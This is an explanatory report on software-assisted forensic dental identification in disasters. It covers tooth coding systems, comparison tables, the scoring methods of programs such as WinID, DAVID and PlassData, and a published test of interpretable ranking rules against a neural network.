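# Explainable Decision Support in Forensic Identification

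## Ranked candidates and the expert who signs the identification

Forensic identification establishes who a dead or unknown person is, mostly by comparing records. Specialists examine the body and record their findings (the postmortem record), then compare them with information about a missing person from before death (the antemortem record), such as a dental chart, an X-ray, a fingerprint card or a DNA profile. After a plane crash or a flood, there may be hundreds of each. Software then makes the first comparisons and ranks the candidates, the people whose records it has compared with the unknown person's, from most to least plausible. A human expert decides whether any candidate is the right person and signs for the decision. Explainable decision support is software that also shows the expert how it produced the ranking.

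Forrest (2019), in *Forensic odontology in DVI*, writes that every wrong identification harms two families, the one that receives a stranger's remains and the one that never gets its relative back. This happened after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. The Local's *Tsunami child handed to wrong family* (2006) describes a British mother who had to exchange one urn of ashes for another because officials had released bodies to relatives who recognised them by sight.

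INTERPOL's *Disaster Victim Identification Guide* (2023) is the standard that police forces share for this work. It treats visual recognition as an indication of identity at most, because disasters disfigure bodies and stress impairs the judgement of those asked to recognise them. INTERPOL relies instead on three primary identifiers, any one of which can be enough alone: friction ridges (fingerprints and the similar patterns on palms and soles), teeth, and DNA. Clothing, jewellery, tattoos and scars are secondary and usually serve as supporting evidence. Ridge patterns form before birth and persist. Teeth outlast the soft tissues, and each crown or bridge is made for one mouth. DNA is the best way to identify body parts, and it works even when the missing person left no record, because relatives can give samples. INTERPOL also describes ridge patterns as unique to each person, but Forrest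 is more careful, saying that nobody has settled whether every person's teeth or fingerprints are recognisably unique.

How much each identifier contributes depends on what records exist and how soon they arrive. *An Evaluation of the Thai Tsunami Victim Identification DNA Operation* (Crane, Chaseling and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the first five months after the tsunami, teeth accounted for 1,266 identifications, fingerprints for 307, DNA for 15 and physical features for 11. Missing profiles and data management problems limited DNA's contribution. Over longer periods, DNA can reopen cases that looked finished. *New forensic DNA technique identifies second victim of 9/11 attacks* (EMS1, 2026) reports that 1,655 World Trade Center victims had confirmed identities, while about 40% of the dead were still unidentified after 25 years.

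### Why software orders the candidates

*Forensic odontology identification response to terrorist attacks in Paris November 2015* (Toupenay, Ben Cheikh and colleagues, 2020) reports that dental teams charted 22 unidentified bodies and, from dentists' files, 24 missing people after the attacks of 13 November. Even in this small operation, comparing every body with every missing person means comparing 528 pairs of charts, with up to 32 teeth per chart. The tsunami operation in Thailand faced 3,679 unidentified victims. With one antemortem record for each, there would be about 13.5 million pairs.

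INTERPOL advises teams to reduce that work by first dividing the files by sex and age, so that they compare a girl's body only with the records of missing girls. The remaining comparisons are still too many to do by hand, so teams use the software for them.

A dental identification system usually returns a ranked list of candidates instead of only the best one, because teeth can change between the last visit to the dentist and death. The system therefore has to check whether the earlier chart could have turned into the later one, and for any given body several missing people may pass that test. Villegas-Yeguas, R-García and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of Aggregation Operators to improve Human Identification*, give this as the reason why dental systems rank all the available records from most to least plausible.

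### One case from the records to the signature

James (2005), in *Thai Tsunami Victim Identification*, describes the case of a missing ten-year-old boy whose antemortem file, including a dental record, went to Thailand. The police usually find the missing person's dentist and collect the records, and a forensic odontologist (a dentist who specialises in identification) transcribes them into an odontogram, a chart that gives each tooth a code for its condition. Under INTERPOL's scheme, an antemortem coordinator is responsible for this phase, which is often the weak point. The Paris attacks happened on a Friday evening, many dental practices were closed for the weekend, and the 24 charts were not complete until Tuesday morning. Dentists also make mistakes. Forrest reproduces a real record in which the treatment notes list a lower right premolar as extracted, while the diagram shows the molar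 behind it crossed out. The notes and diagram can also both record the same wrong tooth, in which case the error cannot be detected from the written record.

In the mortuary, staff give each body a unique number. Two odontologists examine the mouth together, one looking while the other writes, then they swap roles and repeat the examination. A postmortem coordinator is responsible for the mortuary phase, and a chief odontologist for the dental team. In one case, a boy had a mixture of milk and permanent teeth, which indicated an age of ten years, give or take three months. His lower left second premolar (tooth 35) had never formed, and his antemortem record showed the same tooth missing.

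Examiners brought these two files together without a ranking, after noticing that age, height and swimming trunks fitted. James calls such early finds fortuitous. Soon afterwards the operation moved its comparisons to an information centre, where a program called Plass Data searched the records overnight for possible links. Andersen Torpet (2005), who worked in the operation, writes that the search was meant to display "the most probable candidates" for people to review on screen or on paper. At first, staff without dental training decided which links to examine more closely. The odontologists later took over that task, so that files in need of a thorough examination reached them sooner.

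The odontologist then makes their own comparison, going through both files tooth by tooth, along with X-rays and photographs where they exist. A feature that is the same in both records is a *coincidence*, such as the boy's missing tooth 35. An *explainable discrepancy* is a difference that time or treatment could have produced, such as a tooth that is sound in the antemortem record but filled in the body. An *unexplainable discrepancy* could not arise if both records were correct and belonged to one person, such as a filled tooth that is later sound. Bindslev, Gahn and colleagues, in *Forensic dental identification*, count charting errors and misreadings among the things that can explain an inconsistency, so the odontologist rechecks the source of an apparently impossible change before ruling anybody out. Forrest adds that experienced odontologists exclude a candidate very sparingly when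 they have only written records.

*I.O.F.O.S. Recommendations for Quality Assurance* (2022), from the international organisation of forensic odontologists, defines four grades for the result of a comparison, and INTERPOL has a fifth for cases without enough data.

| Conclusion | What the two dental records show |
|---|---|
| Identity established | Several specific characteristics agree, and the time between the records accounts for any discrepancy |
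| Identity probable | Information is limited, at least one specific characteristic agrees, and nothing refutes identity |
| Identity possible | Information is limited, no specific characteristic agrees, and nothing refutes identity |
| Identity excluded | At least one characteristic refutes identity |
| Insufficient evidence | The data do not permit a comparison |

INTERPOL describes the top grade as "absolute certainty", which describes the examiner's state of mind. The IOFOS wording is more useful to a colleague who has to check the work, because it lists the required findings. Under that wording, the boy's teeth, with one specific coincidence, would support "probable" at most. The operation accepted the identification on dental and physical evidence together. *Automatic removal of soft tissue from 3D dental photo scans* reports that *probable*, *possible* and *insufficient evidence* are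 the usual results for people with little or no dental work, especially in disasters with many victims.

A second odontologist checks the conclusion. In Thailand, a member of the Dutch team did this. IOFOS asks that two odontologists agree and both sign, where possible. The head of the reconciliation team, which compares the two sets of records, is responsible for all its sections. The case then goes to an identification board, which can accept it or return it for more information. The board consists of the heads of the specialist sections and the operation's commander or a delegate. A coroner or equivalent authority has overall responsibility for the identification. In Paris, the commission equivalent to the board met ten days after the attacks and made seven identifications from teeth alone and an eighth from teeth and fingerprints.

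INTERPOL's *Certificate of Identification* (2018) refers back to a comparison report and has lines for signatures, a reviewer and an authorised signatory. An earlier edition on the Polish police website, Policja's *Certificate of Identification* (2013), has a block for the individual expert, with boxes for the grade, a space headed "Reasons" and a signature line. If an odontologist wrote only "first in the ranking" under "Reasons", the entry would not describe any dental evidence.

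### A lead and a conclusion

An expert can use the ranking to decide which records to examine, but needs separate evidence to judge whether two records belong to the same person. *Re-examining so-called secondary identifiers in disaster victim identification (DVI)* distinguishes an investigative phase, which produces a hypothesis about identity, from an evaluative phase, which weighs the evidence for it. The boy's swimming trunks led to a hypothesis about who he was, and his teeth provided the evidence to evaluate it.

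One reason to keep the ranking separate from the identification is that the software ranks someone first even when the right person is not among the candidates. This can happen in what INTERPOL calls an open disaster, such as an attack on a public gathering, where no list of those present exists and nobody may yet have reported the victim missing.

Even when the candidate list contains the correct record, that record is often not ranked first. In 215 forensic cases from two populations, Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues found that an established ordering method placed the correct record at position 3.91 on average, while their own interpretable models placed it at 2.02 to 2.21. That is a large improvement, but an expert who always chose the first candidate would still sign some wrong identifications.

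The remaining difficulty is that records from different people can agree by chance. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a certain pattern of fillings, that the body has it, and that the body belongs to one of 500 missing people, all equally likely beforehand. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the findings are if the records come from one person than if they come from two. Here it is 1 divided by 1/100, or 100. About five of the other 499 people will have the pattern too. The odds that a candidate with the pattern is the right person were 1 to 499 beforehand and are now 100 to 499, or about one chance in six. That chance would be much higher if only three people were missing.

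Nobody can do this calculation properly for teeth. Bindslev and colleagues point out that no useful data exist on how common the various dental features are, so odontologists have neither valid statistics to support their grade nor an evidence-based minimum number of agreements. The grade depends on clinical experience and on scrutiny by at least two independent experts. What the software shows these experts therefore matters more, because they have to judge the features themselves.

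For other kinds of evidence, too, a search comes before the judgement. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a database for similar prints, and a friction ridge expert makes the comparison. For DNA, programs find most of the potential matches, and a biologist confirms them and then calculates the statistics. *The Mass Fatality Identification System*, Gene Codes Forensics' account of its own DNA software, also leaves the final identification to a qualified person "in possession of all the facts". Facial comparison carries less weight. Bindslev and colleagues write that comparing the dead person's face with selfies from a phone can suggest who it is, but that a primary identifier must then verify it.

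### What the expert needs to see

INTERPOL holds that no program "can be more than a helpful tool", so the decision rests with the expert. But the expert may not have enough information to do anything except agree with the program.

Most systems reduce the comparison to a *similarity score*, a number for how well two records agree. If 24 of 28 recorded teeth match, for example, a simple score would be 24/28, or 0.86. This loses information that the odontologist needs. Two candidates can both score 0.86, one because four teeth have been filled since the last chart and the other because four filled teeth have apparently become sound. An odontologist would keep working on the first candidate and exclude the second, unless the chart turned out to be wrong. Plass Data, now called KMD PlassData DVI, is probably the most widely used program of this kind. Its scoring method is not public, as Villegas-Yeguas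 and colleagues note, so the expert cannot work back from the score to the teeth.

There are two ways to explain a ranking to the expert. An *interpretable model* is one whose calculation a person can follow. For example, an odontologist can apply by hand a rule that puts the candidates with the fewest unexplainable discrepancies first and breaks ties by the most coincidences. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray that marks the areas with the most influence on a neural network's score. Somebody has to check that the marked areas really had the most influence, whereas the rule needs no such check because its explanation is the calculation itself.

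An odontologist's signature on an identification means little if the software gives them no way to find good reasons for choosing the third candidate or rejecting them all. The rest of this report is therefore about what the expert must see, beyond a name and a number, to be able to disagree with the system.

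## Comparing two dental records tooth by tooth

To disagree with a ranking, an expert must be able to redo the comparison behind it. For teeth, this takes two charts and a table. An adult normally has 32 teeth, each with at least five surfaces: occlusal (for chewing), mesial and distal (towards and away from the midline of the mouth), facial (towards the lips or cheek) and lingual (towards the tongue). Dentists record the state of these surfaces in notes, X-rays, casts, photographs and scans, but a program cannot easily compare a note with a scan. The odontogram represents the mouth as a row of up to 32 codes, so software can compare two rows position by position.

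There is no single international set of codes. INTERPOL's has the widest acceptance, but the Simplified Coding System is easier to follow because it has only seven codes, each for a whole tooth. Adams and Aschheim (2011), in *Computerized Dental Ranking*, wanted codes that were easy to interpret, unambiguous and quick to enter. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues list them as follows:

- V: the tooth is sound ("virgin") or has not yet erupted
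- F: the tooth has a filling
- S: the tooth has had special treatment, such as a root canal
- X: the tooth was missing before death
- I: an implant has replaced the tooth
- P: the tooth is or was present, but any treatment is hidden, for example by a fracture or a poor X-ray
- N: there is no information

### The lookup table

For each tooth, the program looks up the antemortem code (row) and the postmortem code (column) in the table below. The result is a *match* (a coincidence), a *possible match* (an explainable discrepancy) or a *mismatch* (an unexplainable discrepancy).

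| Before death | V | F | S | X | I | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | match | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| F | mismatch | match | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| S | mismatch | mismatch | match | possible | possible | possible |
| X | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | match | possible | mismatch |
| I | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | possible | match | mismatch |
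| P | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |

N has no row or column, because a tooth without information gives no result at all.

The result in the table depends on which record came first, so V followed by F is a possible match, but F followed by V is a mismatch. Of the 15 pairs of different codes, 11 give a different result when the order is reversed. The pair X and I is among the four that don't, since a dentist can put an implant into a gap and can also take one out.

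The table is crude in that it counts every possible match equally, although a dentist is far more likely to fill a sound tooth than to replace it with an implant. It can also fail for children. When a sound permanent tooth replaces a filled milk tooth, a program that files both under one position will find F followed by V and report a mismatch, even though both records belong to the same child.

### Eight teeth

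The usual international numbering gives each tooth two digits, one for the quarter of the mouth and one for the position counted from the midline. Teeth 31 to 38 are the lower left ones, from the front incisor to the wisdom tooth. Suppose that a missing person's last dental chart and the chart of a body have these codes:

| Tooth | Before death | In the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | V | V | match |
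| 32 | V | V | match |
| 33 | V | V | match |
| 34 | X | X | match |
| 35 | F | S | possible match |
| 36 | V | F | possible match |
| 37 | F | V | mismatch |
| 38 | N | X | no result |

Seven teeth can be compared, giving four matches, two possible matches and one mismatch. Entering the two charts the wrong way round would make teeth 35 and 36 mismatches and tooth 37 a possible match.

An odontologist would look most closely at teeth 36 and 37. The body has a filling in 36, while the dentist's chart has one in 37, right behind it. Perhaps the dentist recorded the filling one tooth too far back. That one error would explain both the possible match at 36 and the mismatch at 37, and correcting it would leave six matches, one possible match and no mismatch. Forrest reproduces a record with a similar mistake, in which one extraction is noted on two different teeth. The counts alone cannot distinguish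 such an error from another person's teeth, but an old X-ray of the two molars probably could.

### How detailed the codes should be

With seven codes, a tiny filling on the chewing surface and a large one across three surfaces are both coded F. More detailed systems record which of a tooth's five surfaces are filled, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 kinds of filled tooth. INTERPOL's current system has 41 codes, and earlier versions had more than 130.

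Fine codes distinguish people whose records would look the same under coarse codes, and they also capture more of the changes in a person's teeth over time. Ata-Ali and Ata-Ali (2014), in *Forensic dentistry in human identification*, give the example of a silver filling on the mesial and occlusal surfaces that has extended to the distal surface by the time of death. This change is explainable, but the reverse would not be. With seven codes, either change would be recorded as F followed by F and would count as a match.

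Every extra code, however, is another decision an examiner can get wrong. Suppose two examiners agree on any single entry 95% of the time (an invented figure), their disagreements are independent, and a mouth has eight treated teeth. With one entry per tooth, the two charts agree completely with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With three entries per tooth, such as the material and two surfaces, the probability is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. Disagreement of this kind does occur. Andersen Torpet expected large variation in how the odontologists in Thailand, who came from many countries, used the codes, and suggested reducing the number of codes. The operation meanwhile added two, for jewellery and unerupted teeth.

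Adams and Aschheim write that charting errors and outdated records commonly produce both explainable and unexplainable discrepancies between two records of the same person. Simpler codes remove some of these discrepancies. If one chart puts a filling on two surfaces and the other puts it on three, both are coded as F and the disagreement "self-corrects". Simpler codes can also hide real differences between two people.

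How much this loss matters depends on the disaster. Adams, Aschheim and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Different Dental Coding Methods on Victim Identification*, took 50 people from dental health surveys as simulated victims and kept 28, 14 or 7 teeth of each. They ranked pools of 50 to 10,000 records against these victims, once with 34 codes and once with four. The 34 codes helped little when pools were small and mouths fairly complete. With larger pools and fewer teeth, the right person ranked lower under the four codes.

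The survey records contained no charting errors, so this test could measure the benefits of detailed codes but not their drawbacks. The same team also compared 50 bodies with 2,464 antemortem records using real data from the World Trade Center, which included errors. The detailed codes still generally did better.

The seven-code system was meant to stay simple while losing less information. In *Computerized Dental Comparison*, Adams and Aschheim (2016) tested it on about 50,000 records. It performed better in most disaster scenarios than the detailed codes of WinID3, the program most used in the United States, but the detailed codes were better for extremely large numbers of records or badly fragmented bodies. Because the seven codes came with a new sorting rule, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the codes.

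The meaning of a mismatch therefore depends on the coding system. With seven codes, it might be a tooth that is missing in the earlier record but present in the later one, which is hard to explain if both records belong to the same person. With surface codes, it might be two dentists disagreeing about the edge of a filling. An expert who is told only that a candidate has three mismatches cannot tell which kind they are.

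### The programs and their scoring rules

*Evaluation of Two Dental Identification Computer Systems* (Al-Amad, Clement and colleagues, 2007) traces dental matching by computer back to 1974. In the 1980s, the US Army Institute of Dental Research developed CAPMI (Computer-Assisted Postmortem Identification), one of the first widely used programs. It compared which teeth were present and which surfaces had restorations, and later versions also compared restoration materials. Its sorting method appeared in the scientific literature. *The Computer-Assisted Postmortem Identification (CAPMI) System* (Lorton, Rethman and Friedman, 1989) describes improvements that followed the 1985 Gander plane crash, which left remains scattered and in fragments.

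WinID followed in 1992 and kept CAPMI's primary codes. It added optional secondary codes, which help the operator assess a candidate but do not affect the score. Under its public scoring rule, a hit earns one point and a miss earns none. The operator can sort candidates in several ways, such as by most hits or fewest mismatches. *WinID2 versus CAPMI4* (Lewis, 2001) compared the two programs on 100 simulated victims and 105 simulated fragments. WinID2 produced 71 correct matches and CAPMI4 produced 48.

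DAVID (Disaster And Victim IDentification) came from the Victorian Institute of Forensic Medicine in Australia in 1997. It has 11 codes for the state of a tooth and scores filled surfaces and milk teeth separately. It gives each pair of codes a number of points instead of counting hits, and Al-Amad and colleagues print the whole table. A crown in both records adds 100 points. A sound tooth that is later missing adds 10, while a missing tooth that is later sound subtracts 1,000, which is usually enough to rule out the candidate. A filled tooth that is later sound subtracts only 100, before the program scores the surfaces. An authorised user can change these numbers to suit the local population, so an expert checking a DAVID score also needs the settings used in that operation.

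Al-Amad and colleagues tested DAVID and WinID3 on 52 acrylic replicas of jaws and skulls, with 77 antemortem records to choose from. Matching by hand took about 22 hours and gave 29 positive identifications. In those 29 cases, DAVID placed the right record among its first seven candidates 11 times and WinID3 did so six times, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185). The comparison favors manual matching because the 29 identifications made by hand also served as the answer key, so the human could not miss any of them. Still, DAVID's first seven candidates left out the right record in 18 cases that a person had matched.

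The two programs also succeeded on different cases. WinID3 did well with full records, where many hits could add up. DAVID found cases that WinID3 missed, involving milk teeth, crowns and bridges, or severe fragmentation. An expert who saw only a ranked list would not see either difference.

In 2004, researchers in Thailand proposed IDIS, which has 29 codes for the state of a tooth. Ata-Ali and Ata-Ali quote an error margin of 0 to 1.19% for it, but they do not explain what counted as an error or how the program scores a pair of records.

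KMD PlassData DVI follows INTERPOL's forms. The version that Andersen Torpet used in Thailand had three-letter codes, with two letters for the material and the third for the type of restoration, followed by capital letters for the surfaces. She also published the weights used in its search. A tooth without disease had a weight of 0 or 1, a decayed tooth 2, a treated tooth 3 to 6, and a missing tooth 7, or up to 10 if it had a replacement. Disease and treatment usually move a tooth up this scale, so an operator could search for bodies whose teeth had the same weight as before or a higher one. The weights express the same idea as the lookup table in numbers. During the operation, the developers added a separate match program with its own sorting algorithm, but she does not describe how the algorithm worked.

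Documents from PlassData's maker, KMD, support the claim that the program's current scoring method is not public. *Match Initiation and Results*, part of the user guide, describes a list that gives the matches, the misses and a "Prop. score" for each pair of files. The guide presents this as a probability score and says the highest numbers offer the best chance of identification. Neither the guide nor the product page, which describes the automatic matching, gives a formula. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the score is a probability in any ordinary sense.

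PlassData gives more information about individual teeth. When a user selects a pair of files, the program displays both odontograms and marks each tooth green for a match, yellow for a possible match or red for no match. The user can also open surface details and any attached images. However, an expert cannot work out how much a red tooth lowers the score.

If any code or surface of a tooth does not match, the whole tooth turns red, so a red tooth may differ on only one surface. A tooth without information turns yellow, whereas the Simplified Coding System gives it no result. Tooth 38 in the example would be a possible match in PlassData, so counts from different programs are not comparable, even for the same two mouths.

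Newer research automates the charting too. In *Can deep learning identify humans by automatically constructing a database*, a neural network reads the tooth numbers and treatments from the X-rays of 1,029 people. The program then compares the teeth position by position, giving 0 points where they are the same and up to 10 where they differ most. The comparison still depends on codes, so a charting error by the network has the same effect as one by a dentist.

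### What an image shows that a code does not

The Simplified Coding System has no code for a crooked tooth, the shape of a root or the outline of a filling. Odontologists use all three when they have images, and two studies suggest how much the images matter.

Maley and Higgins (2023), in *Validity of postmortem computed tomography for use in forensic odontology identification casework*, re-examined 21 cases that their unit in Adelaide had already completed with ordinary dental examinations. Two people who did not know the outcomes charted the teeth again from computed tomography (CT) scans alone and compared their charts with the original antemortem records. They reached the original conclusion in 15 cases. In the other six they were less certain, with four identifications going from established to probable and two from probable to possible.

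The quality of the antemortem data was a better guide to whether the outcome changed than the differences between the CT chart and the original. All six cases with a changed outcome had antemortem records of middling quality. CT alone was enough when the records were good, and neither method established identity when they were poor. CT makes it hard to tell filling materials apart, and metal causes streaks that hide detail. The CT chart differed from the original in all 21 cases, including those with the same outcome. Among the six that changed, the number of differences important enough to affect a decision ranged from 0 to 15.

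Maley and Higgins conclude that the final opinion rests more on comparing images than on matching codes. For example, in one case the dentist's file was neither recent nor detailed and had only two X-rays taken inside the mouth, but one of them clearly showed a retained root, a root filling and several restorations. The examiners established identity with both methods.

The study is small, and it measured certainty rather than error because it treated the original conclusions as correct. The researchers also had to invent their own score for the quality of a record. Images can contribute up to six of its 17 points and distinctive features another six, so the score assumes part of what they wanted to find out. They averaged it with the examiners' own opinions, which mostly agreed with it.

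Gahn, Tarberg and Lörup (2026) tested how well people match images directly by simulating a disaster with X-rays of living patients. Twenty-five observers each tried to match 25 panoramic X-rays, representing the dead, with older X-rays taken inside the mouths of 30 people. The observers used no codes or ranking. Of their 625 answers, 614 were correct (98.2%).

| Observers | Correct | Rated "established" |
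|---|---|---|
| 3 forensic odontologists | 100% | 92.0% |
| 8 oral radiologists | 100% | 95.5% |
| 8 dental students | 98.5% | 66.8% |
| 6 dentists with basic disaster training | 94.7% | 50.7% |

The less experienced observers chose the wrong person eight times and found no match three times. They rated six of the wrong matches "probable" and two "possible", so nobody declared a wrong identity established. The dentists with disaster training did worse than the students, so comparing X-rays evidently takes separate practice. They may have done worse because their courses concentrate on examining bodies and transcribing records.

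Observers relied most on fillings, which the radiologists used in 94% of cases. In an example from Gahn and colleagues, the fillings in three teeth line up almost perfectly when one image lies over the other. In the Simplified Coding System, those teeth would give three matches of F with F, which many other people might share. The radiologists also used bone anatomy in 75.5% of cases, while the forensic odontologists used it in only 10.7%, although both groups were always right. Two experts can thus reach the same conclusion from different evidence, and a chart would contain only part of that evidence.

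The perfect scores call for some caution. Three forensic odontologists made 75 comparisons between them without an error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The cases were also fairly easy. Twenty-four of the 25 simulated victims had fillings, and the latest X-ray from inside the mouth was on average only 1.8 years older than the panoramic one. The observers also knew that the right person was always among the 30, so the experiment could not measure how often an expert wrongly accepts a similar record when the right one is missing.

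## Turning agreements and conflicts into one score

For coded charts, the lookup table gives a program the number of matches, possible matches and mismatches for each candidate. To sort the candidates, the program also needs an *aggregation* rule, which combines these counts into a single ranking or score. More matches should move a candidate up and more mismatches should move them down, but someone has to decide how many extra matches make up for a mismatch, or whether any number does.

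In March 2026, Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues tested 15 such rules on the same cases. They wanted rules that forensic experts could understand and check. The paper gives enough detail for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic by hand, but some of the results do not match the published ones.

### Seven criteria and the established order

All 15 rules use criteria that Adams and Aschheim proposed along with their seven codes. The table below gives the values of these criteria for the eight lower left teeth from the previous section, first as charted and then as if the dentist had recorded one filling a tooth too far back. The percentages are out of the seven comparable teeth. The formulas further on use the capital and small letters.

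| Criterion | As charted | With the filling moved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches (M) | 4 | 6 |
| Number of possible matches (E) | 2 | 1 |
| Number of mismatches (U) | 1 | 0 |
| Percentage of matches (m) | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| Percentage of possible matches (e) | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Percentage of mismatches (u) | 14.3% | 0% |
| Match group (G) | 6 | 9 |

The match group, which Adams and Aschheim call the "exact group", is a coarse version of the percentage of matches. It is 0 for no matches, 1 for 1% to 44%, and 5 for 45% to 49%. It then rises by half a point for every five percentage points, up to 9 for 85% to 90%, and is 10 from 90% up. As printed, the ranges for 9 and 10 both include exactly 90%.

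Adams and Aschheim sort the candidates by match group, highest first. Within a group, the candidate with more matches comes first. If two candidates still tie, the one with the lower percentage of mismatches comes first, and the percentage of possible matches breaks any remaining tie. This is a *lexicographic* order, like a dictionary's, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

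An odontologist can apply such a rule without a computer, but the rule usually ignores most of the information. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates who each have 32 comparable teeth. One has 30 matches and 2 mismatches, and the other has 28 matches and 4 possible matches. The first candidate's match rate is 93.75%, which is group 10, and the second's is 87.5%, which is group 9. The rule therefore ranks the first candidate higher without using the two mismatches.

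Sorting by matches first has some merit, because a single charting error by a dentist does little to lower the correct person's rank.

### Putting mismatches first

Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues expected the ranking to improve if the percentage of mismatches came first. They tried every order of the seven criteria and kept the best: percentage of mismatches, percentage of matches, number of mismatches, number of matches, match group, percentage of possible matches, and number of possible matches. The candidate with 28 matches and no mismatches now ranks above the one with 30 matches and two mismatches.

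The new order is simpler than it looks. Two candidates with the same percentage of matches are always in the same match group, so the fifth criterion can never break a tie. The sixth can't either, because the three percentages add up to 100 and the first two are already equal. The seventh matters only if every comparable tooth is a possible match. In practice, the expert needs to look at the percentage of mismatches, then the percentage of matches, and very occasionally the number of teeth the two records have in common.

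Dealing with conflicts first is an older idea. Workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2013) propose removing every antemortem record with an irreconcilable discrepancy and ranking only the rest. This rule is harsher because one charting error would remove the right person from the list.

The reordering keeps that person on the list, but perhaps far down. Suppose a body has 12 filled teeth and 20 sound ones. The right person's chart agrees on 31 teeth and has a charting error on the last, which gives one mismatch. Another missing person had 32 sound teeth at their last check-up. Under the lookup table, a tooth that was sound before death can never produce a mismatch, so the second person gets 20 matches, 12 possible matches and no mismatches, and ranks above the right one. So would everyone else whose last chart shows only sound teeth. Adams and Aschheim's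 order puts the right person well ahead, in group 10 against group 6.5.

### Averages and fuzzy integrals

A score lets a good value on one criterion make up for a bad value on another, which a lexicographic order does not allow. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues tried several ways of computing such a score.

The *ordered weighted average* sorts a candidate's criterion values from largest to smallest and multiplies each by a weight that belongs to the position, not to the criterion:

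score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₇b₇, where b₁ is the largest value and b₇ the smallest.

The score is the maximum when all the weight is on b₁, the minimum when it is all on b₇, and the average when the weights are equal. The version that did best used "linear" weights, which were meant to give more influence to criteria with strong support. As printed, though, the first weight is 1 and the seventh is 7, so the largest value would count least. The article also does not explain how counts and percentages were put on a common scale, or how mismatches were reversed so that a high value is good. A variant based on the harmonic mean, which small values dominate, did badly.

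A *Choquet integral* gives importance to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. This helps avoid double counting here, because the number and the percentage of matches largely repeat each other. Suppose two criteria have values 0.6 and 0.9, and the second alone has an importance of 0.5 while both together have an importance of 1. Both criteria reach 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 1. Only the second exceeds 0.6, by 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 and brings the score to 0.75. The *Sugeno integral* compares each value with the importance of the criteria that reach it, takes the smaller of the two, and keeps the largest result. The same values give the larger of min(0.6, 1) and min(0.9, 0.5), which is 0.6.

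The team set each criterion's importance by how well it ranked candidates on its own. They also tried a version in which the importance of a group of criteria depends only on its size, which makes the Choquet integral equal to the ordinary average.

### Formulas learned from cases

The last three rules come from machine learning. A *linear regression* gives each criterion a fixed weight and adds up the results. The usual way to find the weights, least squares, needs a correct score for every pair of records, and nobody knows what that would be. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues knew only which record ought to come first, so they used a genetic algorithm. It begins with 100 random sets of weights, favours the sets that put the right records higher on average, mixes them and makes random changes, and repeats this for 1,000 generations. The outcome was:

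score = 0.67 − 0.2891G + 0.4594M − 0.8470U + 0.0214m − 0.1328e + 0.0544E − 0.9323u

*Symbolic regression* evolves the formula itself, trying different arrangements of the criteria with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It ended with a very short one, which uses three criteria:

score = ((M − u) / E) / u

The third model is a small neural network with seven inputs, three layers of 32 units and one output. A standard network of this size has about 2,400 numbers to learn, compared with eight for the linear formula. The team included the network to gauge how much accuracy they might lose by using only models that people can read.

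### The test on 42 cases

The data are 215 pairs of records, 128 from Israel and 87 from Chile, with at least three years between the records in each pair. The Israeli pairs are from real forensic cases. The Chilean pairs come from a dental centre's collection of panoramic X-rays, so the "postmortem" record there is presumably a later X-ray of a living patient. Where no specialist had filled in an odontogram, two members of the team charted it from the X-rays. The team does not mention whether the person charting one record could see the other. If so, the charts would agree better than charts made separately in a dental practice and a mortuary.

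The team set aside 42 pairs for the test, 25 from Israel and 17 from Chile. They divided the other 173 into five parts. Five times, they trained each model on four parts and checked it on the fifth, then they kept the version that did best in its check. In the test, each rule ranked 42 candidates for each of 42 later records. The table shows where the true record ranked, using the best version of each fuzzy rule.

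| Rule | Average | 95th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Aschheim's order | 3.91 | 30 | 36 |
| Reordered criteria | 2.14 | 6 | 34 |
| Ordered weighted average | 2.86 | 11 | 36 |
| Ordered weighted harmonic mean | 6.02 | 28 | 38 |
| Choquet integral | 3.14 | 16 | 35 |
| Sugeno integral | 5.28 | 18 | 35 |
| Linear regression | 2.21 | 6 | 24 |
| Symbolic regression | 2.02 | 4 | 30 |
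| Neural network | 1.94 | 4 | 28 |

Most of the improvement comes from reordering the criteria, which lowers the right candidate's average position from 3.91 to 2.14. Over 42 cases, an expert would look at about 74 fewer wrong candidates before reaching the right ones. The neural network reduces that number by only about 8 more. Its worst case is at position 28, compared with 34 for the reordering, so a single difficult record could account for most of that difference. The team gives no margins of error, and 42 cases are too few to choose between the reordering and the three learned models on these averages.

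The leading rules perform almost equally well on the easy cases. Even under Adams and Aschheim's order, the true record came first in about three quarters of the cases or more. The rest of the average depends on a handful of records. At least three were at position 30 or further down the list, and those three make up at least 96 of the old rule's total of about 164 positions. The 95th percentile and the worst position are therefore worth reporting next to the average. An expert deciding how far down the list to read would reach a different conclusion from each measure. The linear formula has a slightly worse average than the reordering, but its hardest case is ten positions closer to the top.

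A *cumulative match curve* shows, for each position k, the share of cases in which the true record was at k or better. *Automated identification of unknown decedents*, which compared the sinuses on CT scans of ten bodies with scans of 738 people, reports three points of such a curve: 50% at position 1, 80% at position 2 and 100% at position 7. In the dental test, the reordered criteria reached 95% within the first 15% of the list, about six candidates, while Adams and Aschheim's order needed more than 70%, about 30 candidates. The curves for the symbolic formula and the network begin at almost 90%.

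### How far the results carry

The 42 test cases may have been used to choose the order of criteria in the reordered rule. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues write that the order they chose was the best "for our dataset", and that they could have used all the data for the rules without a training step, but reported the test cases so that the results would be comparable. They do not make clear which cases they used to choose the order. Seven criteria can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and the one that performs best on a given set of cases will do so partly by luck.

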